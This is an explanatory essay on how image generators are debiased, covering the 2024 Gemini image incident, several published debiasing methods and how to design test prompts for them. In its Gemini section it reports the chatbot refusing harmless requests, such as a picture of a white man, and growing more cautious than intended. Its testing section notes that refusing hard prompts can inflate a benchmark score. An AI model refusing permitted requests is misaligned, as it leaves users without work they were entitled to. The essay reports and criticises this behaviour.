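# Whether debiasing in image generators holds across all prompts, and how to test it

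## Why image generators are debiased, and what went wrong at Google in 2024

An image generator is a model, or a product containing one, that produces pictures from a written request, called a prompt. Many prompts ask for a person without stating gender or race, such as "a photo of a doctor". The picture still has to show someone, and over many pictures some groups appear far more often than others. Debiasing means any change that developers make to reduce that skew. Developers make and check these changes on a limited number of prompts, but users can type anything, so a correction may fail on prompts nobody tried or alter the results of prompts that never needed it. Google's Gemini chatbot had both problems in February 2024.

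### From random noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* says that Imagen 2, the model behind the company's trouble in 2024, is one of them. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) explains how such models work. During training, engineers gradually add random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To generate a picture, a program reverses the process. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate how much to remove, removes some, and repeats. The original method needed about 1,000 rounds, but later ones need as few as 20.

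The prompt enters by way of guidance. In each round the network makes two estimates, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided estimate = estimate with prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The operator chooses the number *w*. A high value gives pictures that match the prompt more closely and vary less.

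The same prompt gives a new picture each time because the starting noise is new. One patch of noise becomes a man at a desk, another a woman in a corridor. The prompt fixes the distribution of possible pictures, in which some kinds are more probable than others, and a skew is a property of that distribution. To estimate it, Roos and colleagues generate many images from one prompt, mark each as matching the stereotype or not, and take the share that match. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of generators that had been sped up to run in fewer rounds, reports the same pattern for colours. Each picture looked plausible alone, and the narrower range of colours showed only across repeated samples.

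A single batch of pictures can mislead. If a generator draws women in exactly half of its doctor pictures, one in sixteen batches of four will still contain only men. If it draws women in only a tenth of them, about a third of the batches will contain at least one woman and look tolerable. A screenshot is thus weak evidence about a prompt with many right answers. It is much stronger evidence when the prompt narrows the answer, because a single picture of a Black veterinarian is enough to show an error if the user asked for a white one.

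### Where skews come from

The first source is the training data. Developers mostly train on pictures and captions from the web, which lean towards the United States and Europe, as The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator after it created a female* (2024) points out. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) checked the link directly. Its researchers measured how strongly a large web dataset ties various social categories to men or women, then generated 100 images per category with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. The skew in the data correlated with the skew in the images. (The two versions had learned from a sister dataset, which the researchers expected to be similar.)

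A model can also exaggerate skews in its training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which "engineer" yielded about 10% women although women made up 25% of the training set. It is less clear how much of this is real amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion amplified gender skews in occupations by an average of 12.57% in a direct comparison with the training captions. But those captions were more detailed than the test prompts. Roos and colleagues recount that correcting for this mismatch removed much of the apparent amplification, though not all of it.

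Their own experiments show that a model's skew can vary with its settings, which makes it hard to quote a single figure for a model. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in images from one fixed version of Stable Diffusion ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending only on the number of noise-removal rounds. In smaller models trained on deliberately skewed data, stronger guidance was also associated with a stronger skew.

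Image generators also fill in details that the user leaves out. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) notes that "a doctor" may regularly come out as a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake" may always come out tall, tiered and white. In many products, a language model first expands the short prompt into a longer description, and this step can add details too. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), the expansion of "a cab driver" includes the phrase "his weathered face", so the gender is set before the image model runs. In other cases, the image model adds details that the expanded description lacks. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" twenty times. None of the expanded descriptions mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, but all twenty pictures showed someone who looked white, male and young.

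Developers intervene because of results like these. The Australian Academy of the Humanities cites a study in which DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI generator, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". The Washington Post found that a later Stable Diffusion model showed only non-white people as recipients of social services, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were white. OpenAI responded to this kind of bias in July 2022 with a hidden step that added words for race or gender to prompts that lacked them. Developers also have a commercial reason to vary the people shown. A chatbot's users live all over the world, and its developer usually can't tell whom a given user expects to see, so a varied set of pictures has a better chance of including the right one.

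### The Gemini incident

Google added image generation to its chatbot, Bard, at the start of February 2024 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, dated 1 February 2024). A week later it renamed the chatbot Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024). Google's launch announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, promised "wide-ranging visuals" and listed safeguards against violent or sexual content and pictures of named people, but did not mention race or gender. Google did report "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming" of Imagen 2 before release, meaning that testers had deliberately tried to provoke bad output.

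By 20 February users of X were posting results that looked absurd. One viral post showed the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" with a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images, so tests run by reporters are better evidence. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, published in The Verge, describes several. A colleague of Robertson's asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got illustrations of what seemed to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. "A US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women, decades before the first woman sat in the Senate. But "the Founding Fathers", in the plural, produced group portraits of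 almost exclusively white men.

Retellings tend to omit that last result, along with a second one. Before the shutdown, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for an engineer, a teacher, a social media influencer, a handsome man, a beautiful woman and a gay couple. Gemini drew white people for all of them. The newspaper gave no counts, and a handful of pictures can't establish a rate. But these are ordinary requests, just the kind where one would expect a diversity correction to act.

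The other complaint was that Gemini refused some requests. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* quotes its reply to a user who asked for a white man, which said it was "unable to fulfill your request as it specifies a particular ethnicity". But The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gemini fulfilled requests for Black, American Indian and Asian people. Gemini also refused the Associated Press's requests for images of the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. However, the AP ran those tests after Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and the refusals may reflect a separate policy on sensitive subjects.

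Google paused Gemini's generation of people on 22 February 2024 (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, then spoke of restoring it in the "next couple of weeks" (Bloomberg, *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*, 2024), but it took six months. Google announced on 28 August 2024 (date confirmed in Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024) that pictures of people would return over the following days with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers, in English. In the announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google credited "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles" but gave no figures for any of them. Free accounts began to get the feature in February 2025 (*Gemini's Free Version Just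 Removed a Major Limitation*, 2025), though only some had it at first (Li, *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*).

### What Google stated and what others inferred

On 23 February, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published the company's fullest account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and that tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Hassabis described the first cause more briefly, saying Google had applied a well-meant feature "too bluntly" to historical figures, as Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors* reported.

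Neither man described the machinery. "Tuned" could mean further training of the model, or instructions placed in front of it, or a filter behind it. Outsiders filled the gap:

- Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) concluded that Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts, as OpenAI's 2022 method had done. Part of its evidence was a user's claim to have coaxed a description of the system out of Gemini itself, which is poor evidence, since chatbots readily invent such things.
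- Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, offered The Washington Post two guesses. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, perhaps at random, or it might have been generating ten pictures and showing the four with the darkest skin.
- Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, cites anonymous employees for a detailed version: a small language model rewrote "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, each with a stated ethnicity, and passed them to the image model. He adds that the team had warnings of the problem before launch. The outlet is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Google has not confirmed the account.

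Prompt rewriting is a more likely explanation for the historical pictures than reordering. Reordering can only promote images the model has already generated, and a model trained on web pictures would be unlikely to produce an Asian woman among ten German soldiers of 1943 unless something in the prompt led it to. Robertson's screenshot also suggests rewriting, because Gemini introduced its senators as "diverse". Rewriting does not explain the refusals, which Raghavan listed as a separate fault.

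### Two directions of failure

Raghavan's examples fall into three types that are useful for testing. "Someone walking a dog" is a neutral prompt because it asks for a person without stating or implying gender, race or any other attribute under test. "A Black teacher in a classroom" is an explicit prompt because it states the attribute. A historical prompt concerns a real event, period or group whose make-up is documented.

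Debiasing can fail to take effect on neutral prompts, as Baum and Villasenor found with DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the expanded description contained the word "diverse", and slightly fewer than half of twenty pictures showed some variety. When they asked for "rich people", the description no longer contained "diverse", and most of the variety disappeared. The correction depended on the phrase "a group of", which is irrelevant to who the rich are.

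Debiasing can also over-correct, either by acting on explicit or historical prompts, where it should not, or by pushing a neutral prompt past the intended mix. Gemini's images of historical soldiers and senators made the first failure famous, but under-correction may be more common. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) tested a range of generators and found that most avoided inappropriate insertions but still showed too little variety where variety belonged.

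An image generator can get an explicit prompt wrong because of an ordinary stereotype as well as over-correction. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) asked Qwen-Image, a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, for "a woman mover helping with relocation", and every image sampled showed a man. A tester therefore has to check whether an error follows the stereotype or goes against it before attributing it to over-correction.

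Both failures come from the gap between the prompts a developer worked on and the prompts people write. The tuning set is the prompts the developer used to train or adjust the debiasing. A held-out prompt is a test prompt from outside that set. The prompt space is everything users could write, and no test covers more than a small fraction of it; Baum and Villasenor put worldwide output at over 34 million AI images a day by the end of 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on* that Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the incident mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Brin then said that Gemini was already "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". That figure applies only to the cases Google tested, and if engineers repair a product against a list of known failures, the score on that list will rise whether or not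 anything has improved elsewhere.

Switching the correction off for historical prompts, as Ars Technica suggested, would require the system to recognise them first. "1943" is an easy cue, but "a Viking" doesn't include a date, and "a pope" could mean a past pope or the next one. People can also disagree about what the image should show. The Washington Post noted that the Catholic Church bars women from the papacy, but also that several cardinals then in contention were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. Testers can't say which of Gemini's popes was a mistake unless they write down beforehand what each prompt should produce.

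## How generators are debiased, and which prompts each method is tuned on

Developers can debias an image generator at any stage between the prompt and the picture. First, a text encoder, which is a neural network trained on captioned pictures, turns the words into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The image model then uses the embedding in every round of noise removal. So a developer can rewrite the prompt, retrain the encoder or the image model, edit the embedding, or alter the picture as it forms.

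At every stage, the developer needs a signal for which direction to correct in, usually taken from a limited set of prompts. Those prompts are a good first guide to where the correction will work. Researchers mostly use job titles in a fixed sentence, which is not how people write when they want a picture. Apart from OpenAI's rewriting step, all the methods described here run on versions of Stable Diffusion.

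### Rewriting the prompt

The debiasing method that takes the least work changes the prompt before it reaches the image model, as OpenAI's hidden step for DALL·E 2 did in 2022. It uses a hand-written rule and a list of words to choose from. The model doesn't need retraining, and the rule applies to every prompt that meets its condition, including prompts its author didn't anticipate.

The effect depends heavily on the added words. Some researchers add an appeal to fairness instead of naming a group. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, describe a version that appends "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to a request for a lawyer. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, compared the two approaches on 100 professions. Their gender score equals twice the share of the rarer gender, so 1 means an even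 split. Plain Stable Diffusion scored 0.167 (about 8% for the rarer gender). Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" raised the score to 0.292 (about 15%), while naming a group in each request raised it to 0.732 (about 37%).

The gap makes sense because the generator draws each picture separately. The word "female" specifies the gender of the lawyer in a particular picture, while a request for balance doesn't.

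Later rewriters use a language model to choose which words to add. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, start from a simple decomposition, in which *z* is an attribute the user left open, such as gender:

probability of image given prompt = sum over *z* of (probability of image given *z* and prompt) × (probability of *z* given prompt)

The first factor is the image model's ability to draw, say, a female firefighter when asked for one. The second is its habit of making firefighters male. The rewriter keeps the first and replaces the second with a distribution that the developer picks. It works like this:

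1. A language model receives the prompt, with instructions to list every attribute that a generator might fill in from bias, along with "ALL relevant elements" of each one. The instructions include a sample answer covering gender, race and age.
2. A program picks a value at random from the list.
3. The program appends the value to the prompt, which becomes, for example, "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary".
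4. The image generator draws the longer prompt.

Sakurai and Sato made all values equally likely in their experiments, but they also show how to start from employment statistics. The chance of picking a group is then proportional to its real share raised to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a number the developer sets. If women make up 10% of an occupation and men make up the rest, the rewritten prompt specifies a woman 10% of the time at *T* = 1 and 25% of the time at *T* = 2. The figure approaches 50% as *T* grows.

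This method has no tuning set in the usual sense, because it doesn't adjust any model's weights. Its behaviour on a new prompt depends on the list that the language model returns, which varies between models. For 131 occupations, GPT-4o always listed at least two genders. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" for 21 of them and only "female" for 14, although it was instructed to leave out any attribute with a single value.

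Sakurai and Sato generated 210 pictures of nurses per method and classified each one by its closest matches among 1,620 reference portraits. Without prompt rewriting, at least 199 of the nurses matched women. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, at least 95 matched men. With DeepSeek-V3, at least 198 still matched women. Sakurai and Sato call the DeepSeek-V3 result over-correction, but about as many nurses matched women without rewriting, so DeepSeek-V3 seems not to have corrected the gender imbalance. It did change the racial mix, as matches to "multiracial woman" rose from 20 to 103.

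Fu and colleagues rate prompt-based methods as poor at generalising to new prompts, mainly because they assume a person writes the group words by hand for each request. A language model can write them instead, so I expect this kind of rewriter to handle unfamiliar prompts better than most methods, and its failures to depend on the language model it uses.

### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. Shen and colleagues did this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly by training a small add-on to its text encoder. They begin with a target distribution, meaning the mix of groups that the developer declares right. It is an even split in most of their experiments, though in one they asked for 75% young and 25% old people. For gender, each training step runs as follows:

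1. The model draws a batch of 24 pictures from one prompt.
2. A face detector finds the largest face in each picture, and a classifier estimates the probability that it is male or female.
3. A program draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution, in effect by tossing 24 coins, and pairs labels with pictures so that the pictures would have to change as little as possible in total.
4. Averaging over all possible draws gives each picture a probability of receiving each label. If one label reaches 0.8, it becomes the picture's target. Otherwise the picture sits out this step.
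5. Training adjusts the add-on so that the classifier's estimates move towards the targets.

The quantity that training reduces is the alignment loss:

alignment loss = (1/*N*) × sum, over pictures with a confident target, of the cross-entropy between the classifier's estimate and the target

Cross-entropy is a standard penalty that grows as the classifier gives the target label a lower probability.

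Suppose a batch for "doctor" contains 20 apparent men and 4 apparent women. The coin tosses assign "female" to 12 pictures on average, but the number varies. Under the resulting probabilities, the ten pictures with the classifier's highest "female" estimates get "female" as their target, the ten with the lowest get "male", and the four in between get no target. Training therefore keeps the four women female and pushes the six men with the highest "female" estimates towards looking female. The calculation doesn't take the prompt into account, so it would apply equally to a batch for "pope".

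Two further penalties limit the damage. One compares each picture with the one the original model generates from the same starting noise, and the other keeps faces close to real photographs. Training also has to pass the classifier's signal back through about 20 rounds of noise removal. Each round feeds the next, so the exact calculation multiplies their effects together until they grow out of control. Shen and colleagues avoided this by treating each round's input as fixed and adding up the separate contributions.

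The tuning set for the main experiments was 1,000 occupations in one template, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". The 50 test occupations were new, but they sat in the same sentence. A later experiment mixed four types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Used for tuning | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the fixed template | 1,000 | 50 |
| "A person playing {sport}" | 250 | 50 |
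| Web captions that give an occupation with a style or setting | 150 | 19 |
| Descriptions of people, such as "hot personal trainer" | 40 | 10 |

The mix is broader, but each test prompt still belongs to a type that the model met in tuning.

When a picture contains no detectable face, the loss only penalizes departures from the original, so the model learns nothing about balance from figures seen from behind or far away. The training also depends on the classifier's gender labels. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the image model's main network instead of the text encoder, it sometimes produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. They recommend tuning the parts that process language.

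This method probably works best on portraits of people at work, and less well the less a prompt resembles these. Shen and colleagues found that the debiasing carried over to general prompts only to a limited extent, and concluded that fairer results there would require tuning on a wider range of prompts.

*LightFair* (2025) also tunes the text encoder, but without a classifier. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place texts and pictures in a shared space, where a caption lies close to pictures that fit it. "CEO" lies closer to pictures of male CEOs than to those of female CEOs, and "nurse" lies closer to pictures of women. Across 80 occupations, those with a larger difference in distance tended to have a stronger gender skew in the generated pictures.

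For each occupation, the model generates pictures from explicit prompts, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor", and a program averages each group's pictures into a centre. Training moves the embedding of the neutral prompt to make it equally far from every centre. The main loss is the standard deviation of those distances, which is zero when they all match. A second term evens out how well each group's pictures fit their explicit prompts, and a third stops the neutral prompt from drifting away from all the pictures.

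*LightFair* includes a proof that equal distances give equal shares of each group, but the proof assumes that a group's probability depends only on its distance from the prompt. In practice the link is looser. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.73 to 0.30, roughly from an 86–14 split to 65–35. These experiments used only six occupations (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher) in one template, which is very little evidence for predicting results on other prompts, even though the tuned encoder processes all of them.

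### Taking group information out of the embedding

FairImagen, a method by Fu and colleagues, edits the embedding between the encoder and the image model without changing any of the model's weights. It starts with a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer" and "an Asian man holding a phone", each labeled with that group. It uses the embeddings of these prompts to find the directions in embedding space that separate the groups. It then builds a projection, a fixed operation that removes variation along those directions and keeps as much of the rest as possible.

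A toy case with two numbers shows the idea. Say the first number in an embedding records how male or female a prompt is and the second how medical it is, and "doctor" comes out as (0.6, 0.8). The projection turns it into (0, 0.8), which is still medical but no longer male. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and meaning doesn't line up so neatly with them. The program therefore balances two aims:

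minimise −(variation kept) + λ × (group information kept)

A larger λ removes more group information and risks losing more of the prompt's meaning.

Flattening alone tended to produce overly neutral pictures, such as a man with feminine features, so FairImagen also adds a random push back along a group's direction. The size of the push comes from the labelled prompts. To handle gender and race together, FairImagen treats each combination, such as "Asian female", as one group.

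Fu and colleagues used labelled prompts to find the directions, 20 professions to choose settings such as the strength of the random push, and the other 100 professions for testing. Because the labelled prompts describe everyday activities as well as people, the directions could plausibly apply beyond jobs. But this kind of projection removes only group information that lies along straight lines in the embedding space. When Fu and colleagues kept more dimensions of the original embedding, the pictures followed the prompt better, but some of the skew returned.

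### Steering the picture while it forms

Other methods intervene during noise removal. DiffLens (Shi et al., 2025) finds features inside the image model that carry a bias and adjusts them directly. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) points out that DiffLens, like most methods of this kind, needs labelled data and a named attribute such as gender. It therefore cannot correct a skew that nobody has named.

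Vardhana and colleagues try to do without labels. Their method, SelfDebias, first generates 2,000 pictures from one prompt and records the activity in the image model's narrowest layer during generation. A small network learns to translate that activity into CLIP's space. A clustering program then sorts the results into groups of similar pictures, and splits large groups into smaller ones. When a user later asks for pictures, the method estimates how the forming batch spreads over the clusters and adjusts the activity to reduce this quantity:

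divergence = sum over clusters of *P* × log(*P* / *U*)

*P* is the share of the batch in a cluster, and *U* is the target share. The divergence is zero when *P* equals *U* in every cluster. The target shares are roughly even, with less weight on the smaller sub-clusters.

For their occupation tests, Vardhana and colleagues used clusters from a single tuning prompt that names no job, "a photo of a person", and applied them to images of librarians, teachers, analysts and doctors. If the important difference between people in a new prompt's images barely appears among generic faces, the clusters will miss it.

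The clusters also don't have to match social groups. With two clusters, the split among faces happened to follow gender. With five, one contained mostly men, one people with darker skin and one people with Asian features, while the other two were mixed, so an even spread over the five would not mean an even spread over races. The formula makes most sense for a batch, because applied to a single picture it would favour a face halfway between the clusters.

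Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, give each picture its own goal instead. A procedure assigns the picture a group, such as "a female person", so that the assignments follow a preset target distribution. Partway through noise removal, the image model can already estimate what the finished picture will look like. CLIP compares that estimate with the assigned description and with its opposite, and the program shifts the prompt's embedding to bring the picture closer to the assigned one. It repeats this over a range of rounds. The loss has three parts:

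total loss = *a* × (mismatch with the assigned group) + *b* × (mismatch with the user's prompt) + *c* × (size of the shift)

The developer sets the weights *a*, *b* and *c*.

Timing matters for both this method and LightFair. Kim and colleagues hold that early rounds largely fix a person's apparent gender and race, while *LightFair* places those details in the later rounds. But both methods skip the noisiest rounds at the start, and both papers found that intervening late achieves little. LightFair switches to its tuned encoder after the first quarter of the process.

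The CLIP-guided method doesn't learn from training prompts, because CLIP scores each new picture directly. In principle, it could therefore work on any prompt for which CLIP can distinguish the groups. But Kim and colleagues tested it only on the same six professions as LightFair, in the same "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person" template. Even without a training set, a method can have settings that suit only the prompts its developers looked at.

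### Deciding whether to vary people at all

All these methods are meant to vary the people shown for neutral prompts. They differ much more in how they handle prompts that already determine who should appear. Two prompts show the problem when Sakurai and Sato's rewriter gives every value an equal chance.

The neutral prompt is "a portrait photo of a computer programmer". The language model lists male, female and non-binary, and the program picks one. Over many requests, each appears in about a third of the prompts, as intended.

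The historical prompt is "the King of France", a title that only men held. The language model receives the same instructions, including the warning to "think carefully so that you do not miss any biases". If it lists male and female, half of the requests become "the King of France, gender: female". If it lists only male, the instructions tell it to drop gender from the answer, so no gender is added to the prompt. This single-value rule is the only safeguard, and it works only if the language model's list reflects French history, even though the task asks for as many options as possible.

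Race looks even less safe, because GPT-4o returned the same seven racial categories for 130 of the 131 occupations, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 129. Those seven are the ones in the sample answer, which suggests that the models mostly copied it instead of tailoring the list to each prompt. If they returned the same list for the king, six in seven pictures would call for someone who isn't white. Sakurai and Sato did not report a test with kings, but they used "a knight holding a long sword" as one of the prompts to illustrate greater diversity.

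The other methods have different safeguards, or none:

| Method | Prompts behind the correction | What could stop it from varying people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 rewriting | A written rule | A race or gender word already in the prompt |
| Rewriter of Sakurai and Sato | Instructions with one sample answer | A language model that lists only one value |
| Fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues | 1,000 occupations, or a mix of 1,440 prompts | No separate check |
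| *LightFair* | Six occupations | No separate check |
| FairImagen, by Fu and colleagues | Labelled prompts, plus 20 professions for settings | Gender or race cues that survive the projection |
| SelfDebias, by Vardhana and colleagues | "A photo of a person" in the occupation tests | No separate check |
| CLIP-guided method of Kim and colleagues | None for training | The penalty for departing from the user's prompt |

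Fu and colleagues tested three prompts of this kind, "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Naming a group in every request produced some women, while FairImagen's images stayed mostly male. They conclude that FairImagen adapts to what the prompt intends, but this reads too much into the result. FairImagen applies the same projection to every prompt, and most of the other methods in the comparison also continued to produce men. A more modest explanation is that "king" and "pope" are so strongly associated with men that much of the association remains after the projection. If so, an equally strong stereotype about an ordinary job would also remain, because FairImagen can't distinguish a stereotype from a gender the prompt intends.

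SelfDebias goes furthest in the other direction, since it evens out differences that nobody has called unfair. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", Vardhana and colleagues report that scenes without people fell from 20 of 32 pictures to 16. Chance could easily produce a change of that size, but the example illustrates the method's aim. It treats any uneven split as something to correct, which would include an all-male batch of French kings.

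Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model when not to balance gender and race. The loss used by Shen and colleagues accepts any target distribution, so a developer could add historical prompts with their own targets to the tuning set, or apply only the penalty for departing from the original picture to those prompts. Shen and colleagues used an even gender and race target for all four types of prompt in their mix, so the training contained no examples of prompts that shouldn't be balanced.

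A few methods check the prompt before applying a correction. Fair Diffusion, an earlier method by Friedrich and colleagues, acts only if it finds a known occupation in the prompt. Shen and colleagues criticise it for missing occupations that are not on its list. The list can also apply the correction too broadly. If it includes "carpenter", then "a carpenter in a medieval monastery" will trigger the correction just as "a carpenter" does. Fair Mapping adjusts the embedding and, according to *LightFair*, has a separate detector that reads the prompt and switches the correction on or off.

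A detector seems the more promising design, but developers also have to build it from some set of prompts, so it can fail on unfamiliar ones in two ways. It may stay off for "someone walking a dog", leaving the original skew in place, or switch on for "a king", which already specifies gender. In the images alone, the first failure looks the same as a correction that is too weak. A tester who can see whether the detector fired should record that separately from who appears in the picture, because a missed detection and a weak correction need different repairs.

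## Choosing test prompts and stating the right output for each

A tester should write down the right output for each prompt before generating any images, because anyone who has already seen the results can easily pick a target that those results meet. How far the findings apply beyond the test depends on which prompts the tester chose.

### Four types of prompt

Besides neutral, explicit and historical prompts, a test needs person-free ones, which ask for an object, an animal or a scene without people.

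| Type | Example | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Someone walking a dog" | Over many pictures, a mix of people close to a declared target |
| Explicit | "A Black teacher in a classroom" | The stated attribute in every picture |
| Historical | "A US senator in 1850" | The groups on record, in roughly the recorded shares |
| Person-free | "A red car on a bridge" | No added people, and the same kind of car as without debiasing |

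One prompt can belong to two types, depending on the attribute. "A nun reading" fixes gender and leaves race open, so the pictures should all show women but not all of the same race.

DivBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Overcorrection*, labels prompts in this way. Of its 60 entries, 20 leave gender and race open, 20 fix gender and 20 fix race. An entry can fix an attribute through the meaning of a word ("actress"), through a rule (only baptised men can become pope) or through the historical record (no woman has been US president). The researchers checked the historical record by querying Wikidata, a public database.

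Some of the labels are still doubtful. "President of the United States" is as ambiguous as "a pope", since neither gives a date. DivBench also labels "olympic medal winner" as fixed in race, although athletes from all four of its racial categories have won medals. A tester can fix the first kind of entry by adding a date, and should probably drop the second.

Neutral prompts need checking too. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compiled 3,217 prompts meant to leave gender open. A few mentioned a "son", and about 98% of the usable pictures for that group of prompts showed males. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, four language models labelled the prompts one at a time and recognised only 74% to 89% of the neutral ones as neutral.

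Explicit prompts should come in pairs, one following the stereotype and one going against it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* contains 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt and both explicit prompts. Qwen-Image drew the requested attribute in 72% of pictures when the request matched the stereotype, and in 48% when it didn't. The gap was widest in scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, with success rates of 97% and 54%. In those scenes, 31% of the pictures that should have gone against the stereotype followed it instead. Tests that asked only for male movers and female nurses would have missed these failures.

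Some attributes don't suit a picture test. For sexual orientation, disability, nationality and socioeconomic status, the two explicit versions of a scene both succeeded at most 12% of the time, largely because these attributes are hard to see. A generator may appear to have no skew in them because people can't identify them in its pictures.

The tester also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, mostly those about race, religion or profession. If the tester drops those prompts, a generator can improve its score by refusing the hard ones. The tester should therefore count refusals of harmless prompts as a separate type of failure.

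Prompts without people show whether a correction also changes pictures it shouldn't affect. They matter for methods like SelfDebias, which don't target a named attribute. Objects can also carry social associations. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) tested five generators on eight kinds of object, such as cars and laptops, with and without a demographic group in the prompt. The objects changed most when the prompt mentioned elderly people or women, and least when it mentioned middle-aged or white people. The right output for a prompt that mentions no group is fairly clear, but the tester must decide whether a laptop should look different when the prompt mentions a woman.

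### Prompts where groups should differ

A test needs both neutral prompts and prompts for figures such as kings and popes. A generator that always varies people's demographics would pass with neutral prompts alone, while one that never does would pass with only kings and popes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found the first problem in tests of language models, where 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating all groups alike.

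They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to fill the gap. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups. One question, for instance, asks to which group a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups the same. They used two scores:

difference awareness = right distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

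contextual awareness = right distinctions / (right distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but seldom reached 0.75 on either new measure. Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model's answer could change from correctly stating that women were overrepresented in an occupation to stating that neither gender was. Instructions to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered the score on the other new measure.

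*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests instead that models can often identify the relevant group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Results improved significantly when ten models had to identify those differences before deciding. Both studies used text questions, so they are only indirect evidence about pictures, though many image products use a language model to rewrite prompts.

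A good test of an image generator uses pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as "a US senator in 1850" and "a US senator today", and scores the two kinds of error separately. DivBench has comparable scores, called precision and recall. Precision falls when groups appear that shouldn't, and recall falls when groups that should appear are missing. As defined, both depend on which groups appear, not how often, so one woman among 100 farmers could score the same as 50. DivBench also combines the two into a single number, and Adobe's Firefly ranked first on it despite being the generator most prone to over-correction.

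Wang and colleagues also separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. A historical prompt raises mostly descriptive questions. The right mix of people for "a dentist" is a normative question even if the tester uses workforce statistics, because someone still has to decide that the pictures should match the workforce.

### Rival targets for neutral prompts

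About 40% of US dentists are women, according to the labour statistics that Girrbach and colleagues cite. If a generator also shows women in 40% of its dentist pictures, the same pictures match the workforce, fall 10 points short of equal shares, and fall 20 points short for a dental school that wants 60% women in its recruitment leaflets.

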